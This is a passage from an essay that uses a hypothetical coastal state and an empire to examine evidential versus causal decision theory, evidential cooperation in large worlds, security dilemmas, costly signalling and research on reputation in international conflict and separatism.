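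Suppose the empire's spies have convinced it that the coastal state is untrustworthy, and the empire thinks the imitation rate *m* is either 0.2 or 0.8, at even odds. Then the coastal state keeps its agreement. An untrustworthy state is four times as likely to do this if *m* is 0.8 than if it is 0.2, so the empire now gives 0.8 a probability of 0.8, and the rate it expects rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The linear formula gives the same result. The correlation *r* between two untrustworthy states' choices is 0.3²/0.25 = 0.36, so learning that one kept its agreement raises the estimated probability that the other will by 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18.

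| | Before | Agreement kept | Agreement broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected imitation rate | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chance that an unknown island is trustworthy | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| Chance that it would keep a similar agreement while watched | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.600 |

The middle row is already low because the spies' discovery hurt the islands' reputation as much as a sincere breach, and nothing the coastal state does afterwards can change that. The last row also counts the untrustworthy islands that would imitate. After a kept agreement, it is 0.411 + 0.589 × 0.68 = 0.812.

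The right row for the empire to use depends on what the islands will believe when its ships arrive. If they think nobody will find out how they treated an unarmed ship, their dispositions will determine how they treat it, and going unarmed loses 4.7 on average. If they expect the empire to find out, and have the same reasons to care as the coastal state, going unarmed gains about 5.3. The coastal state's conduct is evidence only of how the islands would behave under similar incentives.

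In an earlier example, when ten kept agreements in a row pointed to universal imitation, they hardly improved the empire's opinion of the islands' honesty. But they raised its estimate of the chance that an island would keep a watched agreement from 0.775 to 0.99.

### Where the argument fails

The empire has to work out why the coastal state cooperated. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) examines cooperation between agents that reason alike. He argues that if someone acts only for a particular reason, the act shows nothing about people who don't know or care about that reason. The same rule applies here. In his example, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it. When Bob hurts his left arm, we expect him to bandage his left arm, not his right arm or Anna's, because we understand that Anna wanted to stop the bleeding.

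The coastal state may have had a private reason to cooperate. If the empire thinks there is a 50% chance that the state was about to ask for a loan and would have kept any agreement that week, the state's cooperation raises the expected imitation rate only to 0.56. The state may also have kept its word because the empire could burn its harbour. In that case, the empire can expect the same of any island whose harbour it can burn, but it probably knew that already.

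The islands may also be in a different situation from the coastal state. An island as strong as the empire needs its good opinion much less, so an argument about how weak states should behave would not change that island's conduct. If nobody is watching an island, it has no one's opinion to influence. Other islands may have the same incentives but reason differently, because they act from pride or religious duty or never consider what the empire infers. If only 40% of untrustworthy islands think as the coastal state does, and the others' conduct is unrelated to its choice, the expected share that would cooperate rises by about 0.07 instead of 0.18.

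One agent's choice can be evidence of what others will choose even when their values differ. Oesterheld argues that agents with very different goals can use the same method of deciding, and illustrates this with twenty pure sadists playing a cooperation game in which they win hours to spend torturing someone. If they think alike, each has a reason to cooperate, even though the result is more torture. An observer who saw one of them cooperate could reasonably expect the others to cooperate too, but would be wrong to conclude that they are kind.

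The islands' choices may not look like the coastal state's choice either, since an island with no harbour cannot open one to the empire's ships. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests identifying the "analogous action" in such cases by describing the choice more abstractly, as a decision to follow a certain procedure or to be more helpful to others' values. For an island, the analogous action might be returning shipwrecked sailors. More abstract descriptions cover more islands but make it harder for the empire to predict what any of them will do.

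### What the empire learns and what the coastal state learns

When the coastal state cooperates, the empire expects better conduct from the islands and may treat them differently. The coastal state causes this change, so the change counts under causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects. The coastal state also learns something about the islands from its own decision. If it had been as unsure as the empire about what untrustworthy states do when facing such choices, it should now expect more of them to cooperate. But its decision did not make them more cooperative, so this evidence doesn't count under causal decision theory. It does count under evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news.

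The difference can reverse the advice. In an earlier example, nine states could each make an effort to improve their region's reputation. Each effort took 3 from the state that made it and gave 1 to every state, itself included. Suppose they all decide at the same time without seeing one another, and each thinks the others will all make the effort with the same probability, which is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A state that reasons causally expects four of the other eight to try, whatever it does. It expects to end up with 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 if it tries and 4 if it holds back, so it holds back.

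A state that reasons evidentially treats its own choice as a sample of how the others will choose. If it tries, it expects each of the others to try with probability 0.68, so its expected total is 8 × 0.68 + 1 − 3 = 3.44. If it holds back, that probability is 0.32 and the expected total is 2.56. It therefore tries, as it would whenever the first probability exceeded the second by more than 0.25.

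The gap of 0.36 equals the correlation *r* that the empire used, because in this example the state and the empire start with the same uncertainty. Like *r*, it shrinks with experience. A state that had already watched ten similar states, eight of which made the effort, would be nearly certain that the rate was 0.8. Its own choice would then change its expectations by less than a thousandth, and evidential decision theory would recommend holding back too.

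### Cooperating with a copy

The best-known case of this kind is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An exact copy in the same situation will choose as you do, so you can expect either that you both cooperate or that you both defect, and the first is better. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because your choice doesn't affect the copy's.

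In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter extended the idea to people who are not copies but are all rational. In Oesterheld's simplified version of his experiment, twenty people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. If everybody cooperates, each receives 19 × $2 = $38, and if everybody defects, each receives $5. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning leads one rational participant to cooperate, it will lead them all to cooperate, which he called superrationality. Cooperating is worthwhile on evidential grounds even if agreement is far from perfect, as long as one participant's cooperation raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

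When Hofstadter tried the experiment on friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Some of their reasons would have surprised an observer who saw only their answers. Charles Brenner cooperated because he didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Scott Buresh assumed that everyone had gone through the same mental process as he had. He noticed he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate, and defected because that paid about three times as much. He treated his inclinations, but not his final decision, as evidence about the others.

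Learning what the others will do removes the evidential reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting such games, who tells a participant that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The participant's own choice then hardly changes what he should expect of the others. Real players may respond to such knowledge in a similar way. In experiments by Shafir and Tversky, participants in a prisoner's dilemma defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. This fits evidential reasoning, though the usual explanation is that the players are being irrational. Oesterheld is inclined to think that people have no strong intuitions of this kind in daily life, and infers that those who take such arguments seriously are not strongly correlated with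 the average person.

That would be a problem for a coastal state that hopes its choice is good news about its neighbours. It is less of a problem for the empire, whose inference doesn't require anyone to believe in superrationality. It only requires the islands to respond to whatever consideration moved the coastal state, and that could be an ordinary calculation about future trade.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

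Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, who are few and can usually reward or punish one another directly. His 2017 paper applies it to a universe large enough to contain many agents who reason alike but can never interact. The idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is that one should promote distant agents' values when this requires little sacrifice, because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same for one's own values. Some of the work on ECL was done at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose *Overview* says that ECL is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

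The size of the world matters because it changes how much an agent's values lose when it cooperates. In Finnveden's example, two kinds of agent want different things. An agent of the first kind can benefit the second kind's values by 6 at a loss of 1 to its own, and an agent of the second kind can benefit the first kind's values by 1 at a loss of 1 to its own. Each thinks that by cooperating, it raises the chance that an agent of the other kind cooperates by 0.1. With only one agent of each kind, no deal can benefit both, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06 and a deal requires this product to be above 1.

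Now suppose there are very many agents of each kind, and that each agent's choice also raises the chance that another of its own kind cooperates by 0.2. An agent's own sacrifice is then negligible compared with those of others who share its values. The figure becomes (0.1/0.2)² × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible. The number of agents on each side cancels out, so what matters is how much influence agents think they have over the other kind relative to their own.

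Treutlein (2023) formalizes such reasoning in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is the best response to the others' actions, which are held fixed. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share a joint belief about everyone's actions, and each action is the best one given what it indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. In Treutlein's model, so can any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some players without making others worse off. The concept therefore allows cooperation but often doesn't single out one compromise, and agents who cannot communicate would somehow have to settle on the same one.

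Large numbers also affect what someone undecided between the two decision theories should do. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an FAQ on common objections, describes an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that people should weight each theory's advice by its probability and by how much is at stake. In the nine-state example, making the effort loses 2 on the causal view and gains 0.88 on the evidential view, so a state should make the effort only if it is at least about 70% confident in the evidential view. With a thousand states and the same payoffs, about 0.6% confidence would be enough. This may be more a reason to doubt the method than to make the effort, and the FAQ also expresses some discomfort about acting on a view one finds absurd.

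### The causal theorist's reply and the tickle defence

A causal theorist would say that the other states' choices don't depend on this one. Whatever the true rate is, each of the nine states is 2 better off holding back. If a state makes the effort and finds that the others did too, the causal theorist will say they would have done so anyway. Oesterheld accepts that no experiment can settle this dispute, because it is about what would have followed from a choice nobody made.

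Causal theorists also argue that evidential reasoning leads to bad choices in medical cases. Oesterheld quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclined to chew gum. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone should therefore chew gum, but chewing it seems to be bad news, because it suggests that the chewer has the gene.

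The "tickle defence" is a reply on behalf of evidential decision theory. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* cites Eells (1982) and Ahmed (2014) for it when discussing a similar case about smoking. The gene presumably works by giving people a desire to chew gum, which they can notice before deciding. That desire is evidence that they have the gene. Once they know about the desire, acting on it provides no further evidence of the gene, so evidential decision theory recommends chewing.

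The same defence could weaken the evidential reason to cooperate. If the coastal state's rulers already know how strongly each consideration moves them, they have most of the evidence about the islands before they vote, and the vote adds little. Oesterheld replies that the gene is a separate cause of both the chewing and the disease, whereas agents who reason alike are in effect doing the same calculation, so they reach the same result. This seems convincing for copies, but less so for neighbouring states, which may resemble each other mainly because they have similar advisers, habits and interests. Rulers can notice those influences in themselves well before they decide.

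The tickle defence doesn't affect what the empire can infer, however, because the empire can't observe the coastal state's motives. Suppose half of all people have the gene, and that 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it chew gum. An insurer should then put a stranger's risk of a fatal abscess at about 81% if the stranger chews gum and about 20% if not. The insurer would be right to charge the chewer more, even though chewing lowers everyone's risk. In the same way, the coastal state's act can give the empire strong evidence while giving the state itself hardly any.

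### Similarity, prediction and a circle of three

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (EDT is evidential decision theory), Finnveden distinguishes two ways agents can cooperate without causing each other's choices. You may cooperate because you and the other player are similar, so your cooperation makes theirs more likely. You may also cooperate because the other player is predicting you and will cooperate if they infer that you will.

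Finnveden studies cooperation through similarity, and measures the influence that one agent thinks it has over another. Alice's perceived influence on Bob is the probability that Bob cooperates if she does, minus the probability that he cooperates if she doesn't. It was 0.36 for the nine states. Two agents need not have the same influence on each other, and in one of Finnveden's examples the influence runs in a circle. Alice thinks she has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob thinks he has the same influence on Carol, and Carol thinks she has the same influence on Alice. Each thinks they have no influence on the remaining person. Each has two buttons, one for each of the others. Pressing a button costs $1 and sends that person $3.

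Alice should pay Carol, who can influence her, rather than Bob, whom she can influence. Paying Carol is evidence that Bob also pays the person who can influence him, who is Alice, so she gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. Paying Bob would be evidence that he pays the person he can influence, who is Carol, and Alice would lose $1. All three reason this way, so each pays the person who can influence them and receives money from the person they can influence.

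An agent may therefore have an evidential reason to help someone who will never help it in return. But the coastal state may not be part of any such circle. Oesterheld describes a line of participants who can each give $5 to those further down or keep $2. Participants who don't know their places can hope that the people ahead of them reason in the same way, and cooperation pays if perceived influence is above 0.4. If they do know their places, the first keeps the $2 because nobody is ahead to give it anything. The second can predict this and does the same, and so on. The coastal state might likewise be the first small state that the empire meets. If good conduct helps only the states that the empire meets later, the coastal state gains nothing from the islands' cooperation and would need some other reason to care about their conduct.

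Finnveden's results also don't carry over directly to conduct that the empire sees. He assumes "no prediction", meaning that nothing Bob can observe, apart from his own choice and its effects, depends on what Alice does. Bob therefore can neither see nor predict her choice. But the empire is watching the coastal state, and its treatment of the islands depends on what it sees. The islands may also hear what the coastal state did and could then reward or copy it, so its conduct would affect theirs through ordinary causation. Finnveden expects his results to need many more qualifications without the assumption.

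He does give one example with observation. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, after learning whether that person has paid. Each has little influence over the choice they already know about, but may still have some over the person on their left, who can pay them, so paying can still be worthwhile. But the three observe each other as equals, and none has an empire's power over the others.

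### When the observer already knows the reasoning

If the empire already knows how the coastal state reasons, it learns nothing more from the act. Suppose spies bring it the full minutes of the coastal state's council, which show that the state will keep its agreement and why. The expected imitation rate rises to 0.68 when the empire reads the minutes. The empire is then certain that the state will keep the agreement, whether the imitation rate is 0.2 or 0.8. When the state does so, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and the expected rate stays at 0.68.

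When the record is incomplete, the act still adds a little evidence. Suppose a summary of the minutes brings the expected rate to 0.65. Given that summary, the probability that the agreement is kept is 0.98 if the rate is 0.8 and 0.9 if it is 0.2. Seeing the agreement kept then raises the expected rate only to about 0.66.

Finnveden makes a similar point about influence. If Alice's choice is already known, the probability that she cooperates is either 1 or 0 and stays the same whatever Carol does, so Carol appears to have no influence on her. He concludes that Alice should ignore her own choice when estimating Carol's influence. If Alice and Carol both took their own choices into account, they would lose their reason to help each other.

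The coastal state facing an empire that can read its mind has a version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. You can take a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually end up richer. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one.

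Suppose the empire sets its policy towards the islands as soon as it has read the minutes. Breaking the agreement afterwards cannot change that policy, so a causal theorist on the council would recommend plunder. But the spies would probably have found that recommendation in the minutes. A causal theorist who expected the spies would therefore try to bind the state to the agreement before they arrived, since committing early would cause the minutes to show that the state will keep its word.

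## Whether to cooperate or to prepare for conflict

The coastal state can bind only itself to the agreement, so the empire may still send a fleet to take the harbour. The state's council might therefore want forts, warships and a militia. Before ordering them, the council should consider how much protection they would give and what the empire would infer about the islands from seeing these defences.

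### What arming tells the empire

Suppose 40% of trustworthy states arm and 80% of untrustworthy ones do, since warships are also useful for raiding. The probability that the coastal state arms is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 if most states in the region are trustworthy, and 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68 if few are. The likelihood ratio is 0.71, so arming lowers the empire's estimate that an unknown island is trustworthy from 0.55 to 0.507. If the coastal state doesn't arm, the likelihood ratio is 0.52/0.32, or 1.63, and the estimate rises to 0.610, just above the 0.6 at which the empire goes unarmed.

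The empire was going to send armed ships anyway, so by arming, the islands lose only the unarmed visit that restraint would have brought them. But an empire with a starting estimate of 0.62 would have sent unarmed ships by default. Arming would lower that estimate to 0.578, and the empire would send a war fleet instead.

A trustworthy state that expects an attack also has good reason to arm. If fear of the empire leads 70% of trustworthy states to arm, arming lowers the estimate only to 0.542, and not arming raises it only to 0.575, which isn't enough to change the empire's policy. If fear makes both types arm equally often, the empire learns nothing from either choice. But the empire may not realise how frightened its neighbours are. If it still thinks that only 40% of trustworthy states arm, it will wrongly lower its estimate to 0.507 when a state arms, and its distrust may then become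 self-confirming, as described earlier.

### What arming does for the coastal state

Count the coastal state's survival as 1 and its destruction as 0. Let *q* be the chance that the empire attacks, *s* the chance of surviving an attack, and *k* the cost of arming. The state's expected payoff is

1 − *q*(1 − *s*) − *k*,

where *q*(1 − *s*) is the chance that the empire attacks and destroys it. Arming raises *s*, but it may also raise *q* by alarming the empire. In the three cases below, *k* is 0.02 for a state that prepares and 0 for one that cooperates.

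| | Chance of attack if it cooperates / prepares | Chance of surviving an attack | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from preparing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor far weaker | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Actor nearly equal | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Attack almost certain | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.17 |

These inputs are illustrative, and the ones that decide the result differ from case to case. Arming doubles the far weaker state's chance of surviving an attack, but only from 5% to 10%. If arming raises the chance of attack to 30%, it would have to raise the chance of surviving one to about 43% to be worthwhile. Even if the chance of attack stayed at 20%, the payoff from arming would be 0.80, slightly less than from cooperating.

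For the nearly equal state, the large gain in survival from arming outweighs the provocation as long as the chance of attack stays below 0.35. When an attack is almost certain, arming can hardly make it more likely, so the small gain in survival is worth 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. This is more than arming's cost of 0.02, but would be less than a cost of 0.05.

Concern for the islands can change a close decision. Preparing gives the nearly equal state an advantage of only 0.02. If restraint would also spare the islands an armed fleet, and the state values that at more than a fiftieth of its own survival, it should cooperate.

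A cooperative state still faces some risk of attack. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, summarises three reasons that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for wars between rational agents. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information that they gain from misrepresenting, or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. Clifton considers the third less plausible, because rivals who agree on the odds of winning could draw lots at those odds and avoid the damage of a war. A coastal state with a 5% chance would still probably lose the draw. The commitment problem is probably the most serious for such a state, since it couldn't punish the empire for breaking a promise.

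### Spirals and deterrence

In the table, arming either raises the chance of attack or leaves it unchanged, but arming could also lower that chance. Robert Jervis contrasted two views of arming's effect in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, both sides want only security, but each takes the other's precautions as a sign of hostility and responds with more of its own. In the deterrence model, one side is an aggressor that keeps pushing until somebody resists, and concessions encourage it.

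If arming deterred the empire and halved the chance of attack to 0.1, the far weaker state would get 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.89 from preparing, compared with 0.81 from cooperating. Suppose it doesn't know whether arming would halve the chance of attack or raise it to 0.3, and cooperating is worth 0.81 in either case. It should arm only if it is more than about 56% confident that arming would deter the empire, which seems hard to justify when its forts would fall in nine out of ten attacks.

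The spiral can happen even if no one makes a mistake. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that many of the steps a state takes to become more secure make other states less secure. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but a navy that can keep shipping lanes open can also raid coasts and cut off trade. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes this security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model.

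People in a security dilemma can also make it worse by overlooking the other side's fears. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey told Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. As Jervis notes, the British often forgot that their navy held Germany's colonies and trade hostage. He also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum ranked the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

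Jervis argues that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to join a larger unit, or else to distrust others, keep a large army and attack at the slightest provocation. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, but Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then. The coastal state is more vulnerable than Austria, but it is so weak that a large army or an early attack wouldn't save it. Joining a larger unit might save it, but the obvious one to join is the empire.

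The empire's position is more like Britain's. A state that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of menace, so a few coastal forts might not alarm the empire at all. The table may therefore exaggerate how much a far weaker actor provokes by arming. But weakness also makes the actor easier to attack, and the empire may see no need to wait even if it could safely do so.

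### Reassurance by taking a risk

Instead of arming, the coastal state could make itself more vulnerable to reassure the empire. Kydd has analysed such gestures, including Mikhail Gorbachev's at the end of the Cold War. He finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Suppose the coastal state thinks there is an 80% chance that the empire is peaceful. If the empire is peaceful, the gesture leads to good relations, which are worth 10 to a trustworthy state but only 4 to an untrustworthy one, which would rather keep the option of raiding. If the empire isn't peaceful, it exploits the opening and the coastal state loses *L*. A trustworthy state expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × *L*, so it makes the gesture if *L* is below 40. An untrustworthy state expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × *L*, so it makes the gesture only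 if *L* is below 16. A gesture that risks a loss between 16 and 40 therefore distinguishes the two, but both would make one that risks less than 16.

A very weak state has trouble making a large enough gesture to show that it is trustworthy. Suppose its survival is worth 100 and its forts raise its chance of surviving an attack from 5% to 10%. Tearing them down would increase its expected loss from an attack by only 5. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states would both do that, so the empire would learn nothing. The state would have to give up something that an untrustworthy state would miss more than a trustworthy one, such as fast galleys for raiding.

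Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that reassurance works, because they think states must assume the worst about one another. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Their results make the mechanism more credible, but the participants didn't risk being conquered. A ruler who does might accept less risk than would be best according to the model.

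### Mobilization changes the odds as well

A state pays for forts and warships whether or not war comes, and they improve its chances if war does come. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argues that earlier theories of signalling mostly considered one of two mechanisms at a time. A state can sink costs, which it pays whatever happens, to show how much it cares about a dispute. It can also tie its hands by making retreat less attractive than fighting, for instance with public threats that voters would punish its leader for abandoning. Mobilizing an army does both and also makes war less attractive to the opponent.

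In Slantchev's model, a defender holds a territory that a challenger may want. Only the challenger knows how much it values the territory, and the defender thinks any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The defender mobilizes first. The challenger then gives up or mobilizes too. If it mobilizes, the defender surrenders or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger decides whether to attack. Each side's chance of winning depends on the relative size of the two forces.

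In one of his examples, the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender and fighting costs the challenger 0.35. The defender spends 0.07. A challenger that values the territory at less than 0.33 gives up. Any other challenger spends 0.33 to mobilize, and the defender surrenders. War never occurs, although 13% of the challengers that mobilize are bluffing and would have backed down if the defender had resisted.

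In a second example, closer to the empire's position, fighting lowers the challenger's payoff by only 0.01. The defender now spends 0.25. A challenger that values the territory at less than 0.36 gives up, and one that values it at more than 0.55 mobilizes enough to make the defender surrender. A challenger between these values wants the territory enough to fight for it, but not enough to pay for a force that would make fighting unnecessary. The chance of war is 19%, and the defender's expected payoff is 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the first example.

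By Slantchev's formulas, the defender in the second example would have to spend about 0.80 to deter every challenger, more than the 0.6 the territory is worth to it. He concludes that a commitment to fight can prevent war only if it makes fighting unpleasant enough for the opponent. A far weaker actor can rarely do that. If the empire has 99 units of force and the coastal state has 1, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total, doubling the coastal state's force raises its chance from 1% to about 2%.

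Arms also provide some insurance in case deterrence fails. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on crisis bargaining, argues that this makes mobilization a better signal than theorists had thought, because the money still buys some protection if war comes. But the value of that insurance depends on how much the arms improve the state's chances in a war.

### Hostility and resolve

So far the empire has used the coastal state's arms mainly to learn whether states in the region are trustworthy. It may also learn how hard they would fight. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a study of past disputes, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo follow the political scientist Jonathan Mercer in defining resolve as the extent to which a state will risk war to achieve its objectives. A state can be resolute without being hostile. It might never attack anyone but still defend its own harbour, however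 many lives it lost.

Resistance by the coastal state can protect the islands if it changes the empire's beliefs about the islanders' resolve. Suppose the empire would gain 10 from invading an island if the islanders gave in and lose 20 if they resisted. It would then expect to gain from invading only if the chance of resistance were below one third. The empire thinks it equally likely that 40% of the region's states would resist and that only 10% would, so it puts the chance at 0.25 and plans to invade. If it attacks the coastal state first and meets resistance, its estimate for the island rises to 0.34 and it no longer expects to gain from invading. If the coastal state gives in, the estimate falls to 0.22.

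The same resistance can endanger the islands if the empire attacks out of fear. Suppose the empire doesn't want the islands, but expects any island that is both hostile and resolute to attack its shipping one day and make it lose 30. Striking first would make it lose 6, so it strikes if it puts the chance that an island is both hostile and resolute above 6/30 = 0.2. It thinks half the islands are hostile, whether resolute or not, so the chance starts at 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The coastal state's resistance raises it to 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17, and the islands are still safe. But if the empire also takes the resistance as a sign of hostility, and now thinks 70% of the islands are hostile, the chance is 0.7 × 0.34 = 0.238 and it strikes.

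The actor therefore has to consider how its resistance will look. A state that fights only when imperial troops land on its beaches shows resolve but gives little evidence of hostility, since peaceful states defend themselves too. A state that sinks imperial ships on the open sea gives evidence of both resolve and hostility.

### Making an example of one state

A strong observer may also attack a weak state to avoid looking weak to others, which was one reason Athens gave for attacking Melos. Bormann and Savun's *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* traces this idea to economists' work on firms that start price wars to keep competitors out of a market.

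The classic version is the chain-store game, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local trader decides whether to open a rival shop. If the trader stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the trader earns 1. If the trader enters, the chain can share the market, so that each earns 2, or start a price war, so that each earns 0.

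In the last town the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market. The 19th trader can work out that a price war in the 19th town would therefore be pointless, and enters as well. By the same reasoning all 20 traders enter, and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because fighting the first few entrants seems more sensible.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little uncertainty is enough to make fighting rational. Suppose the traders think there is a 1% chance that the chain likes price wars. An ordinary chain then gains by fighting early entrants, because sharing the market would reveal that it is ordinary. With Selten's payoffs, the first 14 traders expect this and stay out. Some of the last six will probably enter, since the chain has less to gain from its reputation as fewer traders remain.

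Once a trader has entered, a price war costs the chain 2, but the chain gains 3 for each later trader the price war deters. An empire with similar payoffs and many islands still to deal with would crush a challenge over something trivial. The coastal state has influence because it meets the empire early, but this also makes it the most useful state to punish if it defies the empire. The empire has a further reason not to back down, because Jervis observes that other states see retreat as normal for a small power but as a sign of weakness in a large one.

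### Governments and separatists

Governments facing separatist movements are in a position like the chain's, because other groups may be waiting to make similar demands. Griffiths (2017), in *Who Counts?*, notes that a territory's economic, strategic or symbolic value explains only some refusals to let it go. Walter, in *Reputation and Civil War*, argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh mainly to warn its other minorities that secession would be costly.

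Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, tested this idea on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. She measured accommodation on a scale from 0 for none to 3 for independence, with 2 for territorial autonomy. She found that governments were less likely to accommodate a movement if their country had more ethnic groups (coefficient −0.10, standard error 0.05). They were also less likely to do so if more valuable land might come under dispute later. The combined strategic value of the land that other minorities occupied had a negative coefficient, but its economic value did not.

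The result has not held up well with better data. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, compiled a new list of 464 movements in 120 countries. For 1955 to 2002, their list has 450 movements, while the list Walter used had 148. Most of the movements missing from the older list were peaceful, so 55% of its cases were violent, compared with 30% of theirs. When they repeated Walter's analysis with their data, the coefficient on the number of ethnic groups shrank to −0.04 in one version and −0.01 in another, with a standard error of 0.04 in both. They also found that governments were more accommodating than her data had suggested. In a sample they studied more closely, about 80% of movements had won at least one concession.

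Researchers have a similar disagreement about whether concessions to one group encourage others to challenge the government. Walter's *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006) argues that groups decide whether to challenge a government partly by whether it has made concessions before. Forsberg found no such effect on violent challenges after the Cold War. Bormann and Savun examined ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013 and found that territorial concessions were followed by new rebellions only if the government had made them after fighting. The groups that rebelled had neither autonomy nor a share of power in the central government.

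In India, for example, Nehru's government of the 1950s made concessions only to moderates who rejected violence. Other groups responded with more demands for autonomy, but not with organised armed conflict. When Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists in the late 1960s, violent movements spread through the northeast. A Bodo rebel leader said in 1989 that the government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

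This fits the statistical results, although governments may also be more willing to concede after fighting when rebellion is already spreading. If Bormann and Savun are right, the empire has less reason to make an example of a coastal state that asks peacefully for better terms than of one that fights for them, so the coastal state has another reason to ask before it arms.

### Does giving way invite more demands?

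Cooperation could harm the coastal state later if other states conclude that it will always give way. Political scientists disagree about whether they would. In his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*, Daryl Press studied Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War. He found no evidence that they predicted an opponent's behaviour from its past retreats, and concluded that they instead judged its power and its interests in the current dispute. Mercer had argued earlier that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to the situation but its firmness to its character, so a state can gain a reputation for resolve but not for weakness.

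Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that past conduct affects what leaders believe about an opponent's interests, so evidence that they consider interests doesn't show that they ignore the past. They also think Press looked at the wrong moment, because leaders discuss the latest news during a crisis, having already taken the opponent's record into account when deciding whether to start it. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had made deals over Suez and Rhodesia and would do so again. He was wrong about Britain, but his belief contributed to the invasion.

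Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their view on a dataset of 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and let this effect fade over ten years. After controlling for how many disputes a country had been in, they found that countries that had yielded the previous year were more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as those that had not yielded for ten years. Countries that had not won a fight in the last ten years were 50% more likely to face a challenge than those that had won one the year before.

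In an exchange on War on the Rocks, a critic accepted that a state's record probably influences its potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The statistics are compatible with that position. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, whereas yielding over other issues had a far smaller effect on such challenges, which was not statistically significant. Countries that yield may be weak in ways that the controls miss, though the result held in comparisons within pairs of countries.

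For states that had not been involved in the original dispute, the increase was about 60%. If a neighbour would otherwise have a 5% chance of challenging the coastal state, giving way to the empire would raise that to 8%. If every challenge leads to an attack, and the coastal state has a 60% chance of surviving it, the extra danger lowers its payoff by 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012. This is small compared with the gap of 0.10 between cooperating and preparing in the far weaker case.

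These studies examine what observers infer about a state from that state's own record. An empire that saw the coastal state give way might expect the islands to give way too, but only to the extent that it thought they resembled the coastal state. Observers seem to distinguish between territorial and other disputes even when judging a single country, so they would probably distinguish between countries as well.

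### Preparing without threatening

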